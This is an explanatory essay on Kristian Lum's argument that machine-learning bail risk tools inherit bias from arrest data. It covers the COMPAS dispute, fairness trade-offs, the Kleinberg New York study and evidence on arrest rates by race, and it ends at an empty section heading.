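# Kristian Lum on the limits of correcting judicial bias with machine learning

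## Bail decisions, risk scores and the COMPAS dispute

In June 2017 the statistician Kristian Lum, then at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, published a commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour* titled "Limitations of mitigating judicial bias with machine learning". Lum argued that statistical tools meant to correct judges' bias are themselves biased by the past cases they learn from and the recorded results they learn to predict.

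Bail hearings are the clearest example of how US criminal courts use these tools. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides where the defendant will wait for trial. The judge can release the defendant, set a sum of money that the defendant must post before release, or order detention without that option. The judge is not deciding guilt or punishment. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, describe how the decision depends by law on a prediction of whether the defendant, if released, would miss a court date or commit a new crime. New York is one of a few states that tell judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date.

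Wrongly jailing a defendant and wrongly releasing one both do harm. When Kleinberg and colleagues wrote, the average jail stay in New York City was about two months, and people who wait in jail are more likely to be convicted and have worse job prospects afterwards. The judge has the charge, the criminal record and, in some places, notes from an interview about work and housing. The judge also sees the defendant, who is usually still wearing the clothes they were arrested in.

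### How a risk assessment tool is made

A risk assessment tool is a formula or model that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or face a new arrest after release. Its builders start with training data from past cases. Each case has inputs (age, the current charge, earlier arrests, earlier missed court dates) and an outcome label, the recorded result the model has to predict, such as rearrest within two years. Fitting the model means searching for the formula whose predictions come closest to those labels. The builders then test it on cases they kept out of the search, because a flexible enough formula can reproduce the labels it was fitted to without predicting new cases well.

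A risk model produces a probability or a score, and somebody still has to choose a cut-off for detention. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive it from the ratio between the benefit of preventing a crime and the harm of detaining a person, which the data can't determine. If the benefit is twice the harm, a judge should detain anyone whose chance of committing a crime is 50% or more; if it is four times the harm, the cut-off drops to 25%.

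Risk assessment tools vary widely in how many questions they use. New York City's judges already had a checklist of six items, including whether the defendant had a phone, a local address and someone coming to court in support. COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe (now Equivant), uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. It gives a score from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The company keeps the calculation secret.

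The training data for any such tool include outcomes only for defendants whom judges released, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a burglary. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It matters most when someone claims that a model would have made better decisions than the judges, because the judges' decisions determined which outcomes could be observed.

### ProPublica and Northpointe

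In May 2016 ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. It had obtained the scores of people booked in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and had matched them by name and date of birth to the county's criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the working. The central comparison covers 7,214 people, and it counts a medium or a high score as "higher risk", on the ground that Northpointe's own guide for practitioners treats both as worth a supervision agency's attention. These are the counts for the two largest groups:

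| COMPAS rating and two-year record | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica looked first at the defendants who had no new arrest. COMPAS had rated 805 of the 1,795 black defendants in this group (44.9%) as higher risk, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants (23.5%). These percentages are the false positive rates. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, COMPAS had rated 47.7% of the white defendants and 28.0% of the black defendants as low risk. Counting only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk reduced the false positive rates to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the rate for black defendants was then three times the rate for white defendants.

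Northpointe reanalysed the data, and Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the finding. The company uses the same table but a different denominator, everyone whom COMPAS rated higher risk. Of these defendants, 63% of the black ones and 59% of the white ones had a new arrest, so a judge can read the rating in much the same way for both groups. The 805 black defendants who had no new arrest are 37% of the 2,174 rated higher risk, while the 349 white defendants are 41% of 854, so by this measure the higher-risk ratings were wrong slightly more often for white defendants. The two denominators are easy to confuse. In its published answer to the company, ProPublica wrongly described the 45% as a share of the black defendants rated higher risk.

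That answer did make the substantive point that the company had taken its customers' viewpoint. Judges want to know what a rating means, but a defendant who will stay out of trouble wants to know the chance of getting a bad rating anyway. In Broward County that chance was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white ones. ProPublica also fitted a regression that held age, sex, prior offences and later rearrest constant, and reported that black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. The regression left out other factors COMPAS uses, such as education and employment, so the 45% can't be read as the effect of race alone.

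### Why both standards cannot hold at once

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the clash was not peculiar to COMPAS. Write $p$ for the share of a group that has the recorded outcome, usually called its base rate. Write PPV, for positive predictive value, for the share of the group's higher-risk members who have the outcome; this is Northpointe's measure. FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool rated low. The four are tied together by simple counting:

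$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

The first factor depends only on the group's base rate, so changing the cut-off does not affect it. In the Broward data the base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, which makes the factor 1.06 and 0.65 respectively. A tool that met Northpointe's standard exactly, with a PPV of 60% in both groups, and missed 35% of rearrests in each would have false positive rates of 46% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants. To equalize these rates, the designers would have to accept a different PPV for each group or miss a larger share of one group's rearrests. A tool that made no errors would avoid this trade-off, but no such tool exists.

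Two members of the New York team, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, proved a version of this result for scores with Manish Raghavan. A score is calibrated if people given the same score have the recorded outcome at the same rate, whatever their group. As Corbett-Davies and Goel summarise the theorem, outside trivial cases a calibrated score cannot also have the same average in both groups both among people who have the outcome and among people who don't. COMPAS fits the pattern, since Chouldechova found it approximately calibrated by race but with unequal error rates at every cut-off she tried.

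Corbett-Davies and Goel think false positive rates are a poor measure of fairness because they depend so heavily on who else is in the group. Suppose prosecutors start to pursue minor drug offences that mostly involve black people, and the newly arrested are low-risk and go home to await trial. The number of harmless black defendants in jail stays the same while the total number of harmless black defendants rises, so the false positive rate for black defendants falls. By that measure the system has become fairer, even though the only change is that more black people have been arrested.

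They also calculate that equal false positive rates in Broward would require separate cut-offs for the estimated risk of rearrest for violence, roughly 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants, where the best single cut-off is 25%. A white defendant at 20% would then go to jail while a black defendant at 30% went home. They prefer one cut-off for everybody, applied to the most accurate estimates available. But they don't claim that calibration guarantees fairness either. A bank that scored applicants by postcode alone could have perfectly calibrated scores and still refuse creditworthy black applicants who lived in poor districts.

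*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) finds an error in the base rates. The two-year file included people with a new arrest who had entered the data too late for a full two years of follow-up, which inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error barely changes the false positive rates. The corrected base rates are 43% for black defendants and 30% for white defendants, so the gap that drives the conflict remains.

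Both ProPublica and Northpointe used arrests to measure reoffending. ProPublica counted new arrests within two years because, according to Northpointe's guide, the score predicts a new offence over that period. Northpointe's own 2009 validation study had counted arrests that led to a charge. Every percentage above, including the base rates, is therefore based on arrests. Rearrest is a proxy for reoffending, which nobody observes directly, and Lum's objection starts from the possibility that policing makes this proxy less accurate for one group than for another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, published in October 2026, still presents both parties as right and attributes the paradox to differing base rates. That is arithmetically correct, but it leaves open whether the base rates reflect defendants' behaviour or policing.

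### The case for correcting judges

The Broward table compares scores with arrests and doesn't include judges' decisions, so it can't show whether the tool improves on a judge deciding alone. A tool with lopsided errors might still do so. Kleinberg and colleagues made the most thorough argument that it would in a working paper released in February 2017.

The researchers had records of every arrest in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013, including 758,027 defendants who were subject to a pretrial release decision. Judges released 73.6% of them. The team set aside about 200,000 cases for a final check, fitted the model on 443,751 of the rest and measured its performance on the other 110,938. The inputs were the current charge, prior record and age, with no other demographic information. The outcome label was failure to appear in court, the only risk New York judges may consider.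 The paper calls this outcome "crime" for convenience, so its headline figures on crime refer to failure to appear.

The model was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants by a series of questions (has this person missed court before? is the charge a felony?) and assigns a predicted risk to each final branch. Boosting adds up many small trees, fitting each new one to the errors of the earlier ones. The gains over an ordinary logistic regression were about 25% and came mostly from the extremes of the risk range.

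The judges looked worst at those extremes. They released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. A judge might have known the risk and released them anyway, thinking jail too harsh except in the very worst cases. To separate bad prediction from leniency, and to get around selective labels, the team relied on cases being assigned to judges almost at random within a given courthouse and period. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, so outcomes are on record for most of their caseload. The team could take the people these judges released, remove those the model rated riskiest until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter group of judges, and count the remaining missed court dates, without having to guess what jailed defendants would have done.

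The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. Jailing the same number, starting with the defendants the model ranked riskiest, would have cut missed court dates by 20.1%. If the stricter judges had only lowered the risk threshold for detention, all their extra detentions could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. A model fitted only to the lenient judges' releases predicted outcomes about as well in the stricter judges' caseloads, which is evidence against the concern that the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting something missing from the records.

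The best-known results depend on a bolder assumption about defendants whom judges jailed. A model that ranks everyone afresh will recommend releasing some of these defendants, but they have no outcomes to count. The team therefore assumed their outcomes would match those of similar defendants whom judges had released. On that assumption, releasing defendants by predicted risk at the judges' own release rate would reduce "crime" by 24.7%. Keeping "crime" constant instead would lower the jailing rate from 26.4% to 15.4% of defendants, a cut of 42.0%.

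These results depend less on the filled-in outcomes than one might fear, because most of the reduction in missed court dates came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are known. The authors also tried the least favorable assumption they could, that everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear. Under that assumption, the reduction in missed court dates kept 58.3% of its size, falling to roughly 14%, and the reduction in jailing kept 44.2%, falling to roughly 19%. I think a larger reservation, and the main one for policy, is that the simulation assumes judges always follow the ranking. The authors say that only a trial could show what judges would do with it.

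The same rule would also lower rearrests by 11.1%, although the model was not trained to predict them. In a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, where the model was trained to predict either a missed court date or a rearrest, crime would fall by 18.8% at the same release rate, or jailing would fall by 24.5% at the same crime rate.

Inconsistency helps explain why judges do so much worse than a formula with fewer facts. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a second model to predict the judges' decisions, with no information about what defendants went on to do. In the comparison above, jailing people in the order given by this model reduced missed court dates by 13.4%, against 9.9% for the real judges. When judges departed from their own usual practice, perhaps because of a defendant's manner or their own mood, their predictions got worse on the whole. This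 is the most appealing part of the argument for a corrective, since it concerns inconsistency and doesn't assume that judges are prejudiced.

The main simulation's results on race are less favourable than the paper's abstract suggests. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of the people whom judges jailed and 90.1% of those the model would have jailed at the same overall rate, a difference the authors consider within sampling variability. The share falls only when they impose a constraint. In the mildest version, they rank defendants separately within each group and stop detaining black and Hispanic defendants once the numbers match the judges' own, which adds almost no missed court dates. Tighter versions bring the minority share of the jail population down to its share of all defendants, or lower, and still result in less crime than the judges' decisions. All of these rules must use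 a defendant's race, and they generally set a different risk cut-off for each group, which is what Corbett-Davies and Goel object to in the push for equal error rates.

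## Lum's argument that the tools inherit the bias

Lum's commentary appeared on 26 June 2017, four months after the New York team released its working paper. The details below about how corrective tools become biased themselves come from Lum's other work of the period and from later papers on the same problem.

Pacific Standard's *Justice by the Numbers* quotes Lum summarizing the problem as "Bias in, bias out." The phrase covers several mechanisms, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

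### Where bias can enter

The most obvious way to reproduce judges' bias is to train a model to predict their decisions. *Predicting Court Decisions for Alimony* (2020) describes the appeal of such a model, whose rulings shouldn't depend on the time of day or on lunch, but also notes that a model trained on biased rulings will be biased in the same way. The New York team's model of its judges beat the real ones by averaging out their one-off lapses, but averaging can't remove a prejudice that most judges share, because the model learns it as part of how judges normally decide. Bail tools generally avoid this problem by predicting defendants' behavior rather than judges' decisions.

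Judges also shape the training data, because their decisions determine whose outcomes can be observed. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), a survey that Lum co-wrote, discusses the kinds of defendant whom no judge ever released. A model's builders can extrapolate from defendants whom judges did release, or they can assume that all the defendants who were never released would have committed a crime. Lum and her co-authors doubt that either approach will work well, and the second also treats the judges' harshest decisions as correct by definition.

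Past arrests, a common input, depend partly on how police act. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), another paper Lum co-wrote, cites Sandra Mayson's experience as a public defender in New Orleans. Police there arrested black men over trivial things so often that Mayson learned almost nothing from three past arrests on a black client's record, whereas three on a white man's record suggested real trouble. A model that just counts arrests treats the two men alike. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this feature bias and consider it easy to correct as long as the outcome label is accurate. For example, a model that predicts violent reoffending and uses race as an input could learn to give past drug arrests less weight for black defendants.

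Lum's argument is strongest when the model is trained to predict a flawed measure of crime, such as rearrest. A group whose offences more often end in arrest will then look more criminal in the data whether or not it commits more crime, and the model has no other measure of crime to learn from. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) notes that the records err in both directions, since some arrests involve no crime and many crimes lead to no arrest.

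This objection doesn't apply to the main New York simulation, because its label was a missed court date. Bao and colleagues object to that label for a different reason. The law lets courts detain people to prevent flight, but the records count every absence, so a defendant who missed a bus gets the same label as one who fled. Surveys find that people miss court because of work, scheduling and transport, which are harder to manage for some races and classes than for others. This complaint seems weaker to me than the one about rearrest, because the defendant really did miss court. It has more to do with the remedy, since a text message or bus fare might have worked as well as jail.

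### Equal conduct, unequal records

A hypothetical example shows why the problem with rearrest is hard to detect. Two groups, A and B, each contain 1,000 released defendants, of whom 300 reoffend. Police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in group A and 40% of those in group B, perhaps because they patrol A's neighbourhoods more heavily. The records therefore list new arrests for 180 people in group A (18%) and 120 in group B (12%). A model that uses only group membership will assign a risk of 18% to every member of A and 12% to every member of B. A judge who detains anyone above 15% will then jail everyone in A and release everyone in B, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

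An auditor who checks this model for calibration will find nothing wrong with it. Of the people with a score of 18%, 18% are arrested again, and of those with a score of 12%, 12% are. More data wouldn't help, because a million people in each group would only make the estimates of 18% and 12% more precise. Hiding group membership may not help much either if the model uses past arrests, because the same patrols have inflated those too.

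Comparing false positive rates, as ProPublica did, would at least reveal a gap. All 820 members of A without a new arrest scored above the cut-off, while none of the 880 in B without one did. But the tool's maker could answer, as Northpointe did, that the gap follows from different base rates. The comparison also counts people who reoffended without being arrested as non-reoffenders (120 of the 820 in A and 180 of the 880 in B).

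Nobody can tell from the arrest records alone whether the maker's answer is right. Suppose instead that 360 people in A and 240 in B reoffend, and that police arrest half of the reoffenders in each group. The records would again contain 180 arrests from A and 120 from B. The model would now be ranking the groups correctly, but its training data would be the same as in the case where the groups behave alike. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the arrest records.

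*Layers of Bias* (Eckhouse, Lum and colleagues, 2018) places this difficulty in a framework of three layers. The top layer contains arguments about statistical fairness, such as the one between ProPublica and Northpointe. The middle layer is bias in the data, which can distort both the scores and the outcome measures by amounts that nobody can measure. The bottom layer is the question of whether courts should make decisions about individuals on the basis of groups at all. Eckhouse and colleagues conclude that fairness in the top layer is irrelevant without assurances about the lower two. The example supports their conclusion for calibration, because passing the test shows only that the score predicts arrests.

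Better measurement wouldn't satisfy every critic, though. Mitchell and colleagues separate statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world, from societal bias, which is injustice in the world that accurate data would reflect. A perfect record of crimes would have no statistical bias but would still depend on what lawmakers had chosen to call a crime.

### Johndrow and Lum's adjustment

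Lum had already worked on a technical remedy. In *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, released in March 2017, three months before the commentary, Johndrow and Lum (2017) proposed a way to remove race from a model's inputs and tried it on ProPublica's Broward County data.

Johndrow and Lum show why the common approach of leaving race out of the model fails. They used six inputs: age, sex, the number of adult prior offences and three counts of juvenile charges. All six varied with race far more than chance could explain. Without race as an input, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, still put many more black defendants above a 50% chance of rearrest.

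They also reject equal false positive rates and equal predictive value, the standards ProPublica and Northpointe relied on. Both standards compare predictions with rearrest, so if arrests do not accurately reflect offending by race, a tool can meet either standard and still reproduce the error.

Their own standard is statistical parity. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction and $Z$ for race. A prediction rule is fair, in their sense, if

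$$\hat{Y} \perp Z$$

which means that predictions have the same distribution in every racial group. They defend this as a null hypothesis. Nobody can say how much of the recorded difference between races comes from policing, so in the absence of adequate evidence they would treat all races as equally likely to reoffend. They leave it to policymakers and ethicists to decide whether parity is the right condition in a given setting.

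Predictions depend only on the inputs, so if the inputs taken together are independent of race, the predictions must be too. Johndrow and Lum get there by preserving ranks. A black defendant with more prior offences than 70% of black defendants receives the number found at the same point in the distribution for all defendants. If $F_z$ is the cumulative distribution of the input within race $z$, and $F$ is the distribution for everyone, the new value is

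$$\tilde{x} = F^{-1}(F_z(x))$$

This method changes the values less than any other way of giving every race the same distribution. Prior offences are counted in whole numbers, so many defendants tie, and the method breaks ties at random. The authors create 50 adjusted datasets and average over them so that no one person's score depends on luck.

Adjusting each input separately isn't enough. Two groups could have the same spread of ages and the same spread of prior offences, but in one group the offences could belong mostly to young people. A model could use that combination to tell the groups apart. The method therefore adjusts the inputs in sequence, starting with age for race, then prior offences for race and adjusted age, and continuing through the juvenile counts to sex. At each step after age, a regression estimates the distribution of the next input given race and everything already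 adjusted, and the method keeps only the person's rank within that distribution. It does not change the outcome label, which is rearrest within two years.

After the adjustment, the random forest's scores had nearly the same distribution for each race. These are the results at a cut-off of 50%:

| Measure | Inputs | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Original | 24% | 13% | 12% |
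| False positive rate | Adjusted | 18% | 22% | 19% |
| Positive predictive value | Original | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| Positive predictive value | Adjusted | 75% | 63% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | Original | 67% | 68% | 67% |
| Overall accuracy | Adjusted | 67% | 68% | 70% |

The gap in false positive rates between black and white defendants shrank from 11 points to 4 and changed direction. The gap on Northpointe's measure tripled from 4 points to 12, so black defendants rated high-risk were now more likely to be rearrested than white defendants with the same rating.

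The loss of accuracy was slight. The area under the curve, the usual summary of accuracy, fell from 0.72 to 0.71. This is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with a new arrest above a randomly chosen person without one. Northpointe had reported 0.70 for COMPAS on the same data. Johndrow and Lum don't make much of this result, since the test uses new arrests, the label they distrust.

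The method addresses part of the concern raised in the commentary. Because the predictions depend only on the adjusted inputs, biased labels can no longer raise one race's scores above another's, even though the labels haven't changed. In the invented example, both groups would get a score of 15%. That is fair if 300 people in each group reoffend. If the true numbers are 360 and 240, the method has erased a real difference, and it cannot distinguish this case from the first.

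Within each race, rearrest still determines who gets a high score. Johndrow and Lum acknowledge that they assume rearrest is an unbiased measure of reoffending among people of the same race, and that this may be untrue. Suppose that half of group A lives where police arrest 80% of reoffenders, and the other half where they arrest 40%. If 30% of each half reoffend, their recorded rearrest rates will be 24% and 12%. People in the heavily policed half will also tend to have longer arrest records for the same conduct, so they will rank high within their group, and the adjustment preserves that ranking. They would get the group's high scores, although they behave no worse than the other half.

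The authors answer that their method can protect as many variables as necessary, which could include home district. But the builders would have to know beforehand which variables the error varies with, and protecting each one may remove some genuine information. The adjustment also doesn't supply the missing outcomes of defendants whom judges jailed.

I also have a doubt about the null hypothesis, which concerns people whom police have arrested, not the whole population. If police arrest black people on weaker grounds, black defendants may well be less risky on average than white defendants, and equal scores would then overstate black defendants' risk. Mitchell and colleagues warn more generally that a model can pass a fairness test on the people it assesses even if the process that led to their assessment was unfair.

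### Charging and bail

Police and judges continue to shape a defendant's record after the arrest, and Lum studied two points where this happens. *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020) examines the charges that police choose when they take someone to jail. An officer who finds one illegal gun can book the person for three, with virtually no oversight. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool from Arnold Ventures that more than 40 jurisdictions had adopted, uses these police charges. It has to be ready within 24 hours so that low-risk people can go home quickly, but prosecutors take about 48 hours to decide which charges to keep. In the version that San Francisco piloted in 2016 and 2017, a charge such as robbery led to a recommendation against release whatever the person's scores, and some less serious charges raised the recommended supervision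 by one level.

The team matched 1,916 assessments from the pilot to court records and wrote code that reproduced the tool's final recommendation 97.4% of the time. For the 88.3% of cases in which the courts had settled every charge, they ran the code twice, first with the booking charges and then with only the charges that ended in conviction. The recommendation was stricter with the booking charges in 27.4% of cases. The booking charges triggered the automatic recommendation against release in 29.4% of cases, compared with 8.7% for the conviction charges.

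The results by race are less clear. Charges that didn't hold up triggered the automatic recommendation for 24.5% of black defendants and 18.1% of everyone else, but they made the final recommendation stricter for essentially the same share of each group, 27.2% and 27.5% respectively. More of the black defendants were already at one of the two strictest levels on their scores alone, so an inflated charge was less able to make their recommendations stricter. Judges also see the automatic trigger on the form, which may influence them separately, but the study has no data on their decisions. The study does establish that police discretion affects the tool when it is used, which even perfect training data wouldn't prevent.

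Boudin worked for the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which supplied the data. HRDAG (2020), Lum's employer at the time, noted that he was the city's newly elected District Attorney when the paper came out. Using convictions as the benchmark may favour the defence, since a guilty person can win an acquittal, but Lum and colleagues point out that it can also err the other way. Plea bargaining often starts from the booking charges, and people in jail accept plea deals they would have refused at home.

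Lum had measured that pressure three years earlier. *The causal impact of bail on case outcomes for indigent defendants* (Lum and Baiocchi, 2017) used the 2015 cases of a public defender agency, which HRDAG's *How Causal Analysis Confirmed Impact of Cash Bail on Verdicts* identifies as the New York Legal Aid Society. (A journal version with Erwin Ma followed in October 2017.) Simply comparing defendants with and without bail could mislead, because judges may set bail in cases that are more likely to end in conviction anyway. Like the New York team, Lum and Baiocchi relied on the near-random assignment of judges. They used a method called near-far matching to pair defendants of the same sex who faced the same top charge in the same region and were as similar as possible in age, race, income and recent cases, but whose judges differed greatly in strictness.

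Judges set bail for 21% of the defendants on the strict side of these pairs and 16% on the lenient side. The difference in guilty outcomes divided by the difference in bail-setting was 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.49. For every 100 defendants who had bail set only because they drew a stricter judge, 34 more pleaded guilty or lost at trial than would have without bail. A hidden factor could account for this result only if it raised the odds of drawing a strict judge by about a third and the odds of conviction by about half.

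The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Distortion of Justice* (Stevenson, 2016) compared bail magistrates in Philadelphia in a similar way and found that pretrial detention raised the likelihood of conviction by 13%. The New York figure is larger, although one would expect it to be smaller because it measures the effect of setting bail, and some defendants pay and go home. Lum and Baiocchi suggest that the figures may differ because bail does more harm to defendants as poor as those they studied, and because they left out cases that ended at the first hearing, which some other studies seem to include.

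Their paper matters for any risk assessment tool that counts past convictions, as the Public Safety Assessment does, although it doesn't test any tool itself. A defendant who drew a strict judge in 2015 and pleaded guilty to get out of jail has a conviction on file at the next arrest. The tool may give that person a higher score than an otherwise identical defendant who drew a lenient judge. Replacing arrests with convictions in the data would reduce the influence of the police but not this influence of the judges.

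## How far arrest records misstate offending

As the invented example showed, arrest records alone can't show whether a group offends more or police arrest its members more readily. The strength of Lum's objection therefore depends on the share of offences that end in arrest, for each race and each kind of offence. Researchers can't calculate that share without a count of all offences, and no such count exists. Police learn of an offence when somebody reports it or when officers come across it themselves. According to the national victim survey, people reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019, and drug use usually has no victim to report it.

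Much of the research on biased risk scores ignores how arrest records misstate offending. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, note that most tests for bias effectively treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending. *Man and machine* (2026) recommends trusting studies more when they use outcomes such as failure to appear, which depend less on how many police officers an area has. This is a reason to put more trust in the main New York simulation, but it doesn't help with tools that predict rearrest.

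Surveys and police incident reports partly make up for the missing count. In surveys, people report the drugs they have used and the crimes they have suffered. Incident reports often describe offenders who were never arrested.

### Drug offences

According to *Association of Racial Disparity of Cannabis Possession Arrests Among Adults and Youths*, a 2013 report by the American Civil Liberties Union found that black and white people used cannabis at roughly the same rate, but black people were almost four times as likely to be arrested for possession.

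Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*, made a similar comparison county by county. They divided the number of marijuana incidents police recorded by an estimate of how often people broke the law. They based this estimate on the days of use people reported in a national survey, adjusted for each county's mix of age, sex and poverty. In about 70% of the 2,084 counties with data for 2017 to 2019, the resulting enforcement rate was more than twice as high for black people as for white people. In 734 counties it was more than five times as high.

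A day of marijuana use doesn't always carry the same risk of meeting the police, though. Among men aged 18 to 25 above the poverty line, black buyers reported buying marijuana on 10 days a month and white buyers on 7. The black buyers were also more likely to have bought from a stranger (30% against 16%) and in a public place (35% against 20%). When Butcher and colleagues counted days of buying in public instead of days of use, the number of counties with a ratio above two fell from 1,494 to 574. In 372 counties the ratio was below 0.8, meaning white people faced heavier enforcement. *Statistics on Cannabis Users Skew Perceptions of Cannabis Use* reports a similar pattern nationally. Non-Hispanic black people were 13% of the past year's users and accounted for 23% of the drug arrests those users reported, but they also made 24% of the purchases.

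Whether purchases explain the disparity depends on what the judge is worried about. Each purchase is an offence, so someone who buys drugs more often does offend more often. But poorer people may use drugs outdoors because their homes are overcrowded or because they could get into trouble with a landlord, and using drugs outdoors doesn't make anyone more dangerous. Exposure on the street can't fully explain the disparity either, because Butcher and colleagues found a ratio of 2.5 for incidents inside homes, compared with about 3.5 for incidents in the street.

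### Violent offences

For violence the evidence mostly goes against what Lum's argument would lead one to expect. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, used incident reports that police in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. The reports give the offender's race, often from the victim's description, whether or not an arrest followed. The team kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as black or white, which left about 3.5 million. It then calculated the share that ended in arrest:

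| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

White offenders were more likely than black offenders to be arrested for each offence, by a wide margin for robbery and assault. A model trained on these arrests would, if anything, understate the violence of black offenders relative to white ones.

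Most of the gap in arrest rates between black and white offenders comes from where the offences happened. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were black. In and around Nashville, the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of the offenders were black. Within each city, black and white offenders had similar chances of arrest. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the state's figure for black offenders. Detroit had much the same effect in Michigan. South Carolina, however, had a large gap both in its main cities and outside them.

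Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons why police forces that deal with more black offenders make fewer arrests. Police may put less effort into cases with black victims, which these forces would see more often because most violent crime is between people of the same race. Alternatively, residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The incident reports aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, and some of the variation between forces may come from differences in how they record crimes.

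The team also fitted a regression to see whether race still mattered after controlling for the victim, the weapon, the setting and the police agency. The odds of arrest were nearly the same for black and white offenders in assault cases, but about 27% higher for white offenders in robbery cases. When the team checked the model by giving more weight to different kinds of case, the estimate for race changed in size and sometimes in direction, so no single figure from this regression can represent the effect of race on arrest. For example, white offenders usually had higher odds of arrest when the victim was white, but the difference was smaller or reversed when the victim was black.

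These reports cover only crimes that police knew about. The national victim survey also covers unreported crimes. For the four kinds of violent crime that both sources measure, the racial mix of the offenders victims describe roughly matches that of the people arrested. This suggests that black and white offenders face similar chances of arrest on average. It gives some support to the proposal to predict only violent arrests but doesn't make those arrests an accurate measure of violence. A tool trained on data from all of Tennessee would rate people in Nashville as much more dangerous than people in Memphis who commit assault just as often. It would also underestimate the risk posed by people likely to commit rape, since only about a quarter of the recorded rapes led to an arrest.

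### The effect on risk scores

Most of the tools in use mix these kinds of offence, because they count past arrests or convictions for anything from drug possession to robbery. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimated the net effect on four scores in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, using court records from Harris County, Texas, for 1992 to 2012. Two were the scores for new arrests and new violent arrests from the Public Safety Assessment, the tool in Lum's overbooking study. The others came from a Virginia pretrial tool and a British reconviction scale.

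The team drew 10,000 people from the records and calculated their scores. It first compared black and white people of the same sex and age group who had similar numbers of arrests for each kind of offence. Their scores were nearly equal, but this comparison assumes that equal arrests mean equal offending.

Zilka and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the offences that never led to arrest. They divided each group's arrests by its arrest rate, which they took from national surveys of drug use and of crime victims. If police make 20 arrests and the arrest rate is 10%, for instance, there were 200 offences, 180 of them without an arrest. A computer then distributed the missing offences at random within each group, with better odds of receiving one for people who already had arrests of that kind. Finally, the team compared black and white people with similar totals of real and simulated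 offences. The table gives the amount by which black people's scores exceeded white people's, as a percentage of each tool's range:

| Score | Similar arrests | Similar estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, new arrest | 1.11% | 7.12% |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.88% | 4.65% |
| British reconviction scale | 0.54% | 4.47% |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.76% | 10.72% |

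On the six-point scale for new arrests, the gap grew from about 0.06 points to 0.36. That is modest for one defendant, but it would move some people across a cut-off. The gap in the violence score grew less, probably because the general score is more sensitive to arrests for drugs and drink-driving, for which black men's arrest rates are particularly high.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The surveys are national, and arrest rates in Harris County may differ from the national ones. The figures in the table also assume that people with an arrest record committed all the missing offences. Relaxing that assumption, or changing how heavily the allocation of missing offences depended on past arrests, made little difference to the comparison of black and white people. The results for Hispanic people were unstable, partly because the victim survey included too few of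 them. Zilka and colleagues also tried multiplying black people's arrest rates by five, which increased the gaps to between 8.6% and 18.2%. Given the findings on robbery and assault, testing lower rates would have been more informative, but they didn't do so because they reasoned that a smaller disparity would not increase the harm.

### When an extra input makes predictions worse

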